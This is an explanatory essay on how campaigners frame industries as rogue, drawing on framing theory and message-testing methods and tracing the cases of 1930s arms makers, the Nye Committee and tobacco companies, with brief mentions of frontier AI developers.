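# Casting industries as rogue: moral frames from the merchants of death to AI developers

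## What makes an industry look rogue and not merely harmful?

Campaigners have tried for about a century to turn profitable, legal industries into moral outcasts. They took on arms makers in the 1930s, then tobacco companies, then producers of coal, oil and gas. Since 2023 some have made a similar case against frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In each case, campaigners accuse the industry of more than causing harm. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet most people regard car makers as ordinary businesses with a safety problem. An industry begins to look rogue when people believe that its managers know what they are doing to others and carry on, which calls into question its everyday business as well as its lapses.

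Scholars who study campaigns against industries use the term "frame" for a description of a problem that includes a cause, a culprit, a moral judgement and a remedy. A rogue-industry frame presents the companies as culprits who knowingly do wrong. The companies usually reply with a counter-frame that shifts the blame or emphasizes what everyone would lose without the product.

### What a frame contains

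The definition owes most to the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), who argued in *Framing* that people who frame an issue define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example was American news coverage during the cold war. Reporters treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. One sentence can do several of these things, and a text need not do all four. Omissions also matter. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Entman observed, American leaders debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and by tacit agreement nobody pressed for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

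As evidence of the power of framing, he pointed to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same option was described as 400 people dying for certain, 22 percent chose it. The effect is real, but it is a poor guide to what a campaign can do, because the disease was imaginary, nobody had an earlier opinion about it, and the facts were the same in both wordings. A campaigner who calls an industry rogue brings in new facts and accusations, and the industry responds.

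In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, the sociologists Benford and Snow (2000) were interested in activists rather than news reports, so they divided framing by task. Diagnostic framing identifies what is wrong and who is to blame, prognostic framing proposes what to do about it, and motivational framing gives people a reason to join in. Entman's problem, cause and judgement all fall under diagnosis, and his remedy falls under prognosis. His scheme has no counterpart to motivation, since a reporter can frame a war without asking readers to do anything.

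Allies tend to disagree about what causes a problem. Peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous but argued bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated world order or the superpowers. This matters because the choice of culprit narrows the range of remedies that sound reasonable. People can also blame one party and be angry at another. Benford and Snow cite a survey in which Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government. People may likewise accept that a company caused some harm but direct their anger at the officials who let it happen.

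### From accident to intent

Whether an industry looks rogue or merely harmful depends mostly on how people explain the cause of the harm. The political scientist Deborah Stone supplied the standard vocabulary for these explanations in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, first published in 1989). Campaigners, officials and companies compete to have their own causal story accepted because to identify a cause is, in Stone's words, "to place burdens on one set of people instead of another" (quoted in Regina Lawrence's *Framing Obesity*, 2004).

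The textbook section *Developing Causal Stories* lists Stone's four kinds of causal story as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. They differ in whether someone acted on purpose and whether that person intended the result. Suppose a river floods a town. If heavy rain caused it, the flood is an accident and nobody is to blame. If the council let builders drain a marsh upstream without foreseeing the flood, the harm is inadvertent, and the fitting remedy is better planning. In a mechanical story, someone's intentions are carried out through an intermediary, such as a sluice that opens as its designers meant it to, regardless of who lives downstream. In an intentional story, a person or group knowingly causes the harm.

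Few company directors want their customers or neighbours dead, so a strict standard of intent would clear nearly every industry. Campaigners therefore try to show that companies knew about the harm. If the builder upstream had an engineer's forecast of the flood and drained the marsh anyway, most people would judge him much as if he had wanted the flood. The textbook section also counts companies that chose profit over pollution control as intentional cases. This is why campaigns against industries so often focus on documents, and on what managers knew and when. Defenders attribute the harm to bad luck, honest ignorance or customers' choices.

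### Four tests of a public risk

Constance Nathanson (1999), in *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, compared the American campaigns against smoking and against guns, using interviews with activists, archives and published accounts. She found that people portray dangers along a few predictable lines. They may portray a risk as taken on deliberately, which makes those who bear it culpable, or as involuntary, which makes them innocent. They may also portray it as threatening everyone or only a particular group, as arising within the individual or from the environment, and as visible or invisible. She called universal, environmental and involuntary risks the "most acceptable", evidently meaning acceptable as grounds for public action, since she also argued that people need little proof before they reject a risk that others impose on them.

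Lawrence kept three of these lines but replaced visibility with whether somebody knowingly created the danger, a question she drew from Nathanson's research and Stone's work. Her four tests are whether people see a risk as involuntary, universal, arising from the environment, and knowingly created. She wrote that the further public talk moves in these directions, the more likely opinion is to favour policies that burden powerful groups. She added that campaigners also need a coalition and a political opening.

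Obesity met some of the tests but not others. Lawrence coded 136 front-page and editorial-page items from the *New York Times* from six years between 1985 and 2003, and compared them with television news and nine or ten other newspapers. By 2003, lawyers had sued McDonald's on behalf of obese customers.

Food companies were in trouble in 2003 but were not rogue, because campaigners had clearly met only the environmental test. Claims that blamed the wider food and activity environment, from portion sizes to the marketing of junk food in schools, rose from one in the 1985 sample to 42 in the 2003 sample. Campaigners made little progress on involuntariness. Reports of the McDonald's lawsuits almost always included a reminder about personal responsibility, and general claims about personal responsibility rose from one in 2002 to 15 in 2003. Lawrence was unsure about universality. Reporters increasingly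 wrote that most Americans were overweight, but obesity has no equivalent of second-hand smoke, so a thin person does not obviously suffer from what somebody else eats. The knowledge test was not met either, since nobody had yet produced documents showing that food companies deceived the public about their products.

Gun control campaigners had an even harder time. Nathanson pointed out that "safe cigarette" and "responsible smoker" sound faintly absurd, but even many gun control advocates speak of safe guns and responsible gun owners. The campaigners often spoke of children, although the most likely victims of gun violence were young black men in inner cities and people who killed themselves. Their opponents had also claimed the language of rights. One 1993 issue of a National Rifle Association magazine had 34 references to the Second Amendment or to gun ownership as a constitutional right.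 Nonsmokers, by contrast, had claimed a right to clean air before the tobacco industry began advertising "smokers' rights". Nathanson attributed the difference to the histories and cultural baggage of guns and cigarettes, not to anything inherent in the objects.

The evidence for the tests is thin. Lawrence studied what journalists wrote and did not measure whether the change in coverage led to any law. Nathanson worked from two campaigns, and the tests draw heavily on the success of one of them, tobacco control, so that success cannot also confirm them. The tests are best treated as a good description of what campaigners need to establish, and their predictive value is unproven.

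### Product, users and makers

People who oppose an industry may object to its product, its customers or its companies. Anti-smoking campaigners targeted each of these at different times. An American Cancer Society official recalled that in the early 1960s the society cast the cigarette as the villain and the smoker as the victim, and ruled out attacks on Philip Morris or R. J. Reynolds because its divisions in tobacco-growing states feared for their fundraising. The volunteers who founded the Group against Smokers' Pollution in Maryland in 1971 went after smokers, partly to make smoking so unpopular that people would quit. By Nathanson's account, it became politically safe to attack the companies openly only in the late 1980s. Public health campaigners have since called the exposure of tobacco companies' conduct "industry denormalisation", to distinguish it from efforts to discourage or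 shame smokers.

A moral frame can cast an industry as rogue only if it blames the makers. Hostility to a product leads towards warning labels, redesign or a ban, and hostility to its users leads towards rules about where they may use it. Hostility to the makers leads towards lawsuits, forced disclosure and politicians who refuse their money. A poll that finds dislike of a product is therefore weak evidence of how people regard the companies behind it. A teacher may distrust chatbots and despise pupils who hand in essays written with them, yet have no opinion of the firms that build them.

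### Agreement, salience and action

Suppose that a campaign has chosen to blame the makers of a product, and most people tell a pollster that the charge is true. Their agreement is separate from the issue's salience, which here means how high it ranks among the things people care about. (Entman uses the word for how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience, and Benford and Snow use it for how close a frame is to people's beliefs and daily lives.) Someone may sincerely agree that an industry lies to the public and still put the issue far below rent, wages and hospital waiting times when deciding how to vote.

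Pollsters can see the gap by changing the question. In an agree-or-disagree question, the pollster raises the issue and often supplies an argument too. Entman, following the political scientist John Zaller, noted that most people answer survey questions using considerations supplied by the wording. If the pollster instead asks people to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list, they have to bring up the industry themselves. A large majority can agree with a statement about an industry even when very few people name it in answer to the open question.

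Getting people to act is harder still. Benford and Snow distinguish winning agreement from moving people "from the balcony to the barricades", and the two can conflict. In Benford's study of the American movement for nuclear disarmament, activists who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They kept going by appealing to duty. Smoking is an example on a national scale. Between 1954 and 1970, the share of Americans who agreed that cigarettes cause lung cancer rose from 41 to 70 percent. In Nathanson's judgement, the new belief had its most important results outside federal law. It gave irritated nonsmokers a legitimate target, and they took their fight to restaurants, workplaces and local councils.

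Benford and Snow also list what helps a frame catch on. Campaigners do better when their conduct matches their claims, when they can point to events that look like evidence, and when their speakers have standing. Peace groups in the 1980s liked to feature former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll, as speakers. Benford and Snow say that much of their list is hypothesis, and they found few studies of frames that failed. Researchers who study mostly successful movements will tend to overrate whatever those movements had in common.

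### How campaigners test a message

Campaign organisations try out wordings before they spend money on them, and they use several methods whose results are easy to confuse.

In a focus group, a moderator leads perhaps eight or ten people through a discussion. Campaigners learn which words people use for the problem, what they misunderstand and what objections they raise unprompted, but not how common these reactions are. Entman also warned that one participant can lead the rest, so an apparent consensus may reflect the view of whoever spoke first.

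In a dial test, people watch a speech or an advertisement and turn a dial, or move a slider on a screen, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. The researcher gets a line that rises and falls with each sentence, usually with separate lines for different parties or age groups. The test is good for finding a phrase that puts off half the audience. A high line means that people enjoyed the sentence, and they may well have enjoyed it because they have always believed it.

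A MaxDiff (maximum difference) test ranks messages by how compelling people find them. Each person sees a few messages at a time, picks the most and least compelling, and repeats this with other combinations. A simple score for a message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it. A message that appeared 1,000 times, with 400 picks as most compelling and 100 as least, scores 0.3. The forced choice is useful because people who rate messages one by one tend to call all of them fairly convincing. But the score is purely relative. If every message became weaker to the same degree, the ranking would not change, so it can't show whether the top message is strong or only better than the others.

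Only a randomised message trial measures a change of opinion. The researcher randomly assigns people to see one of several messages or none, then asks everyone the same questions. Because the groups differ only by chance, a difference in their answers beyond sampling error is the effect of the message. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points either way, so a true effect of two points would usually go undetected. Reducing the margin to two points takes roughly 5,000 people per group. Even in a large trial, participants read the message because the researcher showed it to them, usually answer minutes later, and often don't see the industry's reply. Unless the researcher also asks them to rank issues or tracks whether they sign, donate or vote, the trial measures only agreement.

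A message can therefore rank first in a MaxDiff test without changing opinion. If 60 percent of the public already think an industry puts profit before safety, those people will repeatedly pick a message that says so. In a trial, though, agreement might be 60 percent in the group that saw no message and 61 percent in the group that saw it, because the people who liked the message already agreed with it. A duller message containing a fact most people had not heard might rank in the middle and persuade more of the remaining 40 percent, or it might persuade nobody. The ranking cannot show which, because everyone who contributed to it saw the messages and there was no control group.

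## Where did "merchants of death" come from, and why did the phrase lose its force?

Campaigners against arms makers worked long before dial tests and randomised trials, so nobody measured their story's effect on opinion as it spread. The surviving evidence is their own writing, the record of a Senate inquiry, several laws and, from late 1935, a few polls.

Much of the charge against arms makers predates the First World War. Around 1907 peace campaigners began singling out large European firms such as Krupp, Vickers and Schneider-Creusot, and a scandal in Britain soon helped them. H. H. Mulliner, a director of the Coventry Ordnance Works who wanted more government orders, told the Admiralty he had secret intelligence of a German plan to overtake Britain in shipbuilding. The story reached the newspapers, Parliament paid for four more ships, and Germany raised its own spending in response.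 Criticism died down once the war began and returned when people in the winning countries started to ask what they had won.

The phrase came from a 1932 profile of Sir Basil Zaharoff by the French journalist Xavier de Hauteclocque. Zaharoff had grown rich selling arms for Vickers, sometimes to both sides of a conflict. The French title described him as a magnate of sudden death, which became "merchant of death" in the English translation.

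Two American publications of 1934 brought the idea to many more readers. *Fortune*, a magazine for businessmen, ran "Arms and the Men", a long article chiefly about the European firms, and *Reader's Digest* reprinted it. Helmuth Engelbrecht, who taught at the University of Chicago, and the journalist Frank Hanighen published *Merchants of Death*, which became a Book of the Month Club selection. The book was milder than its title suggests. The American Conservative's 2021 essay *Merchants of Death* calls it even-tempered and notes that it explicitly denied that munitions makers were the sole cause of war. But readers often took away a simpler argument, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate* sums up as the claim that arms makers and bankers had manipulated the United States into the war to protect their profits.

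The historian Christopher Capozzola, in the Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), says that the theory had believers on the left and the right, in the Allied countries and in Germany. Schools and private clubs held debates about it. Believers disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted to forbid any profit on arms, while others would have allowed the profit but kept the companies out of foreign policy.

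### What the Nye Committee found

The Senate inquiry began in 1933, when Dorothy Detzer of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom asked three senators to investigate the arms trade, according to Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. One of them, the North Dakota Republican Gerald Nye, became chairman of a special committee that opened its hearings in September 1934. Before the hearings began, he promised that the inquiry would show war to be "a matter of profit for the few". The committee held 93 hearings over 18 months and heard more than 200 witnesses, including J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont, according to the U.S. Senate's short official history, *Merchants of Death*.

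The committee investigated whether arms makers had helped bring the country into the war in 1917. It also looked into bidding for naval contracts, wartime profits and the arms trade of its own day. The historian David Shorten argues in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that the committee's main concern was with arms sales that fuelled wars in South America and helped rearm Germany.

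The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) was damning about that trade. It found that almost every American company under investigation had at times resorted to what amounted to "a form of bribery" of foreign officials or their friends. The committee found no record of any munitions company supporting a proposal to limit arms, but it found many opposing such proposals. American shipbuilders paid an agent to attend the Geneva naval conference of 1927, and the agent claimed credit for its failure. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works in Maine asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a Japanese war scare, although the paper that first ran the story had already discredited its source.

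The most useful letters for campaigners were those that showed what executives knew. The president of Electric Boat, discussing the finance for Peru's purchases, wrote that the weapons would not ensure victory and would "tend more to bring conflict to a point", but his company sold them anyway. A salesman for Federal Laboratories said that "the unsettled condition in South America has been a great thing for me". By Lawrence's test of whether somebody knowingly created a danger, the arms makers of 1936 did far worse than the food companies of 2003.

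The committee could not prove the charge that had made it famous. It conceded in its report that the evidence did not show wars starting "solely because of the activities of munitions makers", and according to the Senate's own history, members found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy. The report also made it harder to say who was to blame. Almost none of the companies made only weapons, and some of the biggest suppliers, such as DuPont and General Motors, sold mostly civilian goods. Government departments had helped with foreign sales, which the War Department encouraged so that the firms would still be in business when the next war came. A careful reader could therefore blame the War Department as much as DuPont.

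The hearings ended in early 1936, after Nye suggested that the late Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, had withheld information from Congress as it considered declaring war. Democratic senators had tolerated 18 months of accusations against companies, but the accusation against Wilson made them furious, and the Senate cut off the committee's money.

### The Neutrality Acts

Congress passed neutrality laws in 1935, 1936 and 1937. The first embargoed arms exports to countries at war and set up a board to license the arms trade, and the second added a ban on loans to those countries. According to the Senate's history, the committee inspired all three laws. In December 1935, committee member Bennett Champ Clark argued in *Harper's* for renewing and expanding the first act, as Teaching American History's *A Senator Defends the First Neutrality Act* recounts.

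The link is real but should not be overstated, because the committee's own report shows that the Senate had been ready to pass an arms embargo before Nye called his first witness. President Hoover had supported an embargo in 1932 and 1933, and the Senate had adopted one without opposition before Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut got the bill killed on reconsideration. The hearings probably made it much harder for the industry's allies to block another embargo. They did not lead to public ownership of the arms industry, which the Senate's history describes as the committee's goal, and in 1936 Congress rejected limits on sales of oil, copper and steel to countries at war.

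Many historians later blamed the neutrality laws for helping Nazi Germany, and the committee's reputation suffered too. According to the publisher's summary of Matthew Ware Coulter's *The Senate Munitions Inquiry of the 1930s*, historians of the cold war era typically presented the inquiry as a naive isolationist hunt for evil arms dealers, whereas Coulter treats it as a study of how government, companies, unions and banks worked together. Capozzola adds that the committee's detailed work on how the country mobilised in 1917 proved quite useful to the War Department when it had to mobilise again.

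### What the public thought

The largest count of opinion on arms profits comes from Britain. In the Peace Ballot of 1934 and 1935, the League of Nations Union asked people whether governments should agree to prohibit the manufacture and sale of arms for private profit. A newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive, gave the result as 10,417,329 in favour and 775,415 against. The respondents were not a random sample, because about 250,000 volunteers for a campaigning body carried the ballot from house to house, and people who disliked the campaign could decline to fill it in.

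American evidence is patchier. The Harvard Crimson's *Students Oppose Private Manufacture of Munitions* reported that 678 of 945 students wanted to prohibit private profit from munitions, and credited the Senate hearings with the result. A student newspaper's poll is weak evidence of national opinion, and this one has no earlier poll to compare it with.

In December 1935, while the inquiry was still running, 74 percent of Americans wanted to spend more on the air force and 7 percent wanted to spend less, according to Gallup's *Public Opinion On U.S. Neutrality & Defense*, a compilation covering 1935 to 1941. For the army, 48 percent wanted more spending and 11 percent wanted less. Many people evidently wanted more weapons while the case against arms makers was getting the most attention.

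Pollsters also asked whether the United States had been wrong to enter the First World War. An unnamed 1935 poll found that 70 percent thought so, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *U.S. Policy of Isolationism*, and Gallup found 64 percent in April 1937. In the comments that Gallup printed, people said that the war had not made the world safe for democracy, ended wars or solved America's own problems. People could regret entering the war for these reasons without blaming arms makers, so the figures don't show that the public believed the merchants-of-death story, though they are often used as evidence that it did.

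### The arsenal of democracy

Gallup (1941), in *Stay Out of Europe's 'Shooting War' but Help Great Britain, Voters Say*, tracked whether Americans thought entering the war in 1917 had been a mistake. In November 1939, two months after war began in Europe, 59 percent still thought so. By December 1940 the share had fallen to 39 percent, and 42 percent said entry had not been a mistake. Gallup noted that opinion first changed sharply only after Germany overran western Europe in the spring of 1940.

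Attitudes to arms production changed too. In interviews between 18 and 23 December 1940, Gallup (1941) found that 58 percent thought warplane production was not going ahead fast enough, while 28 percent were satisfied. Most people already wanted faster production when President Roosevelt told the country on 29 December that it must become "the great arsenal of democracy". By late January, *68% of Americans back plan to lease, lend materials* (Gallup, 1941) reported majority support for his proposal to supply Britain. Most Americans still did not want to fight, and 83 percent said in March 1941 that they would vote against entering the war.

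The companies had begun trying to repair their reputations before the war. Capozzola says that DuPont and the Morgan banking family quickly learned that they needed public relations advisers, and in 1935 DuPont adopted the slogan "Better Things for Better Living... Through Chemistry", which doesn't mention gunpowder. The polls cannot separate the effect of such advertising from that of the war. But business leaders evidently still felt exposed when Congress was debating whether to repeal the arms embargo. Time's *War Party* quotes the president of the US Chamber of Commerce assuring his members that businessmen wanted "no profit advantage" from the destruction.

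The Senate kept watching the contractors after the Nye inquiry. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, Congress hastily voted more than $10.5 billion for defence, and on 1 March 1941 the Senate unanimously approved Senator Harry Truman's proposal for a special committee to investigate how officials were awarding contracts. Truman, who dismissed the Nye inquiry as demagoguery, worried that the money would make "the big men bigger". His committee went after waste and padded bills. It was concerned with the industry's lapses and whether companies were giving good value, whereas Nye had asked whether private companies should be in the arms business at all.

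### Napalm, cigarettes and Ukraine

The phrase returned to common use during the Vietnam War. Students concentrated their protests on Dow Chemical, which most households knew for its kitchen wrap but which also made napalm, the jellied petrol that American aircraft dropped on Vietnam. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police clashed with students who were trying to stop Dow from recruiting on campus. Dow replied that it had a duty to supply the armed forces and that opponents of the war should take their objections to the government. This counter-frame shifted blame to officials, much as the Nye Committee's own findings could have done.

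Campaigners against smoking then took over the phrase. Larry White used it as the title of his 1988 book on the American tobacco industry. By 1994 it was familiar enough for Christopher Buckley to joke about it in his novel *Thank You for Smoking*, in which lobbyists for tobacco, alcohol and guns call themselves the Merchants of Death. Cigarettes killed the people who bought them, so the charge against their makers did not depend on a conspiracy between governments. A foreign enemy was also unlikely to make cigarettes a patriotic necessity.

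Writers on both the left and the right still try to revive the original version. The American Conservative complained in 2021 that weapons contractors had escaped public attention, and Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) called for a new Nye Committee after President Trump requested a $445 billion increase in the defence budget.

In Europe, by contrast, officials and investors have become more favourable to arms makers since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many sustainable investment funds used to exclude weapons makers along with tobacco companies. In March 2025 the European Commission proposed a plan, initially called ReArm Europe, to raise up to about 800 billion euros for defence. The same month, the fund manager Allianz Global Investors relaxed the rules that had kept some of its sustainable funds out of defence companies, and the European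 Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, widened its lending to military projects. The bank continued to refuse loans for weapons and ammunition, so some of the stigma remains. These institutions acted under pressure from governments, so their decisions are only indirect evidence of what the European public thinks of arms makers.

### Did the threat defeat the frame?

The dates in the Gallup series suggest that it did. Opinion barely moved when war broke out in Europe but shifted a great deal after France fell. However, Americans already wanted more warplanes in 1935, when the frame was at its strongest, so the usual explanation, that people forgave the arms makers because they needed the arms, doesn't quite fit.

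A better explanation is that Hitler replaced the arms makers as the culprit. In the merchants-of-death story, salesmen stir up quarrels between countries that might otherwise live in peace. Gallup found that in the same months more Americans came to think Hitler wanted world domination, and a government with that aim did not need arms makers like Vickers to push it into war. The Vietnam War fits this account. The American military needed napalm as much as it had needed warplanes, but many Americans doubted that the enemy threatened them, and the old charge came back. If this explanation is right, pointing to a foreign rival, as AI companies do when they talk of a race with China, protects an industry only to the extent that people fear the rival.

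The alternative reading, that the frame succeeded for a few years on its own terms, holds for some of the campaigners' goals but not others. They wanted exposure and an arms embargo, and they got both, although Congress lifted the embargo in November 1939. They also wanted to take the profit out of arms, but that effort failed before any foreign threat turned opinion against them. The committee lost its funding in 1936 in a quarrel over Wilson's reputation, some four years before the polls turned.

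## How did tobacco companies come to be seen as deceivers?

Unlike arms makers, tobacco companies could argue that the people their product harmed had chosen to buy it, often for decades. From 1966, every American packet also carried a health warning. By Nathanson's test of whether people take on a risk deliberately, smokers were culpable, and a company that sold them a legal product with a warning looked no worse than a distiller.

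Juries reasoned in much the same way. Rose Cipollone, who had started smoking as a teenager in the 1940s, sued three cigarette companies while she was dying of lung cancer. In 1988 a federal jury in New Jersey ordered one of them, Liggett, to pay her husband $400,000, but it held her 80 percent responsible for her illness, and an appeals court threw out the award. Campaigners who wanted to blame the companies first had to change how people understood the choice to smoke.

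### Undoing the informed choice

A customer's choice excuses the seller only if the customer roughly understood the risk and could stop. In 1988 the US Surgeon General concluded that nicotine is addictive in much the same way as heroin and cocaine. A 15-year-old who plans to quit at 20 may know that cigarettes cause cancer, but he has not agreed to still be smoking at 40. Most smokers start in their teens, which is one reason Joe Camel, R. J. Reynolds's cartoon mascot, caused such anger.

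By 1970 most Americans already agreed that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so a company accused of concealment could tell a jury that it had hidden nothing people didn't know. But the companies also wanted smokers to doubt the danger, and insisted in public that nobody had proved the link. Once company documents emerged showing what executives had known, campaigners could present the industry's public doubt as a lie, whether or not every smoker had believed it.

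The most famous denial came on 14 April 1994, when the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. Each said he believed nicotine was not addictive. Until then, the charge of deception had rested on decades of advertisements and press releases. The hearing gave campaigners film of seven men raising their right hands and then denying what most smokers knew from experience. *Tobacco Industry Denormalization* (2004), a campaign booklet from Canada's Non-Smokers' Rights Association, still carried a photograph of the scene, with a caption accusing the executives of "wilful blindness". It is hard to say how many minds the hearing alone changed, because reporters began publishing internal company papers within weeks.

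Some lawyers went further than calling the companies liars. G. Robert Blakey had drafted the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress passed to help prosecutors pursue organised crime. In a television interview that the booklet reprints, the interviewer objects that tobacco, unlike the Mafia, is a legitimate industry. Blakey disagrees, saying that since 1953 its business has been a front for a scheme to defraud the public and addict children. His answer is a clear example of the rogue-industry frame because it condemns the ordinary sale of cigarettes as well as the lies told about them.

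A court later accepted much of this argument. The Justice Department sued the companies under the racketeering act in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* recounts that she ordered them to publish corrections about the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, the false promise of "light" and low-tar cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine, and the effects of second-hand smoke. The companies appealed for years, and the first corrections did not appear until November 2017.

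### Victims who had chosen nothing

Smokers were less to blame because of addiction and concealment, but they had still lit the first cigarette, unlike a nonsmoking waitress in a smoky bar. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that nonsmoking women married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer more often than those married to nonsmokers. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency classed second-hand smoke as a cause of human cancer and estimated that it killed about 3,000 American nonsmokers a year through lung cancer alone. The danger was now involuntary and environmental, and it threatened anyone who shared a room with a smoker.

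Campaigners in many countries have since used this argument. *A systematic review of second-hand smoking mass media campaigns (2002–2022)* covers 73 campaigns in 50 countries. Researchers measured smoking-related outcomes in only 11 studies, but in ten of them people understood the risk better afterwards.

Second-hand smoke is an incomplete case against the companies, though, because it is smokers who pollute the bar. A nonsmoker who learns about the danger may well be angrier with the man at the next table than with Philip Morris, and the usual remedy, an indoor smoking ban, burdens the smoker.

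To blame the makers, campaigners had to show that they had hidden the danger of secondhand smoke too. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) found evidence of this in internal documents and in court and regulatory records. The industry set up the study, which compared exposure to smoke at work and at home, to produce data favourable to its position on workplaces. From 1996 it used the study's conclusion, that people breathe less smoke at work than at home, to argue against restrictions that would have protected workers such as waitresses.

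### What the advertisements said

For a few years, American broadcasters that ran cigarette commercials had to give free time to anti-smoking messages. That ended around 1970, when Congress took cigarette commercials off the air, and according to the National Cancer Institute, nobody ran a systematic national campaign against smoking for the next 30 years. States ran their own campaigns instead. In 1988 California's voters raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and set aside a fifth of the money for tobacco education. The state began advertising in April 1990.

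One of the state's first commercials showed an executive in a smoke-filled boardroom telling his colleagues that the business needed thousands of new smokers every day to replace those who quit or died. After the 1994 hearing, the state made a commercial from footage of the chief executives' denials. Other advertisements dealt with second-hand smoke, including a billboard on which a man asks a woman, "Mind if I smoke?" and she answers, "Care if I die?"

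Bruce Silverman, who ran the campaign's advertising agency in the mid-1990s, called the attack on the industry the "bedrock" of all its messages about health, addiction and quitting. The attack also led politicians sympathetic to the industry to try to soften the campaign or shut it down, and health groups defended it with press conferences and advertisements of their own. Other governments were wary of attacking a legal industry that might sue them.

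In 1998 Florida started "truth", a campaign aimed at teenagers. Its television advertisements showed young people confronting the tobacco industry, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes. That November the tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by 46 states and agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Some of the money was used to set up the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative, which took the Florida campaign national in February 2000.

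The foundation reasoned that teenagers smoke because smoking looks independent and rebellious, and that telling them not to smoke only adds to the attraction, so it offered them something else to rebel against. Its best-known commercial, "Body Bags", shows young people piling 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each American killed by smoking that day. Other commercials quoted the industry's own statements about marketing and health. The actors looked like risk-takers, and none of the commercials told viewers what to do. The foundation also promoted "truth" as a brand, with T-shirts and stickers.

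At the same time, Philip Morris was running "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign against youth smoking that began in 1998 with a budget of more than $100 million a year. It featured likeable teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke, and did not mention addiction, long-term disease or the companies. The campaign was also a counter-frame, because it made smoking a matter of each teenager's strength of character. According to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025), internal documents show that companies designed such campaigns mainly for public relations. The companies counted favourable media coverage and never checked whether fewer teenagers smoked.

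### Which message did people find convincing?

The main early evidence for attacking the industry in antismoking advertisements came from focus groups. Goldman and Glantz (1998), in *Evaluation of antismoking advertising campaigns*, reviewed 186 groups in which more than 1,500 children and adults discussed 118 broadcast advertisements, along with some that never aired. They sorted the advertisements into eight strategies and concluded that the two most effective were messages about second-hand smoke and about the companies' manipulation of the public. Messages about addiction and quitting worked when combined with those two. Messages about teenagers' access to cigarettes, short-term effects, long-term disease and being unattractive to the opposite sex did not work.

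The groups came from California, Massachusetts and Michigan, and were run by the advertising agencies that held the states' contracts and so had an interest in the results. Goldman and Glantz also compared cigarette sales in California and Massachusetts and concluded that more aggressive advertising reduced smoking more. But the two states differed in much more than the tone of their commercials. In the late 1990s, Massachusetts spent about $2.33 per person each year on its campaign and California about 40 cents, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Changing Adolescent Smoking*.

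Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Cornelia Pechmann and Ellen Reibling had 12- to 16-year-olds assess advertisements from several states. The most persuasive ones, such as Vermont's, showed attractive young people turning down a cigarette, an approach close to the one Philip Morris used.

*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002) compared the national "truth" and Philip Morris campaigns, using telephone surveys of young people before "truth" began (6,897 interviews) and about ten months into it (10,692 interviews). To check that respondents had seen a commercial, interviewers described its opening and asked what happened next. By this test, 75 percent of 12- to 17-year-olds had seen at least one "truth" commercial and 66 percent had seen one from Philip Morris.

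Each commercial could score up to 4 points, one each if the viewer found it convincing, found it attention-grabbing, thought it gave good reasons not to smoke, and talked to friends about it. The averages were close, 2.79 for "truth" and 2.57 for Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke". The gap was much wider among teenagers who already smoked, who gave "truth" 2.62 and "Think. Don't Smoke" 2.05. Advertisements about long-term disease did about as well as those about manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with Goldman and Glantz's conclusion that disease messages fail.

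Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002) reported that young people exposed to the "truth" campaign held more anti-tobacco attitudes, while those exposed to the Philip Morris campaign were more open to smoking. All of this research compares whole campaigns, and "truth" differed from its rival in its sponsor, actors, tone and use of death statistics as well as in its attack on the companies. Even if "truth" was the better campaign, the comparison can't show that blaming the companies was the reason.

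### How much of the fall in smoking did "truth" cause?

The share of American students in grades 8, 10 and 12 (about ages 13 to 18) who smoked fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. In 2005, Farrelly and colleagues estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6 percent without the "truth" campaign. The difference is about 22 percent of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

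They got this figure by comparing television markets. The campaign bought more airtime in some of the country's 210 markets than in others, and an annual survey of about 50,000 pupils showed how many smoked in each. The researchers measured exposure in gross rating points, the percentage of the target audience reached multiplied by the average number of times each of those people saw a commercial. So 10,000 points means an average of 100 viewings per teenager in the market. More exposure went with less smoking. The link was weak in the first few months and stronger by 2001, as one would expect if the commercials were working.

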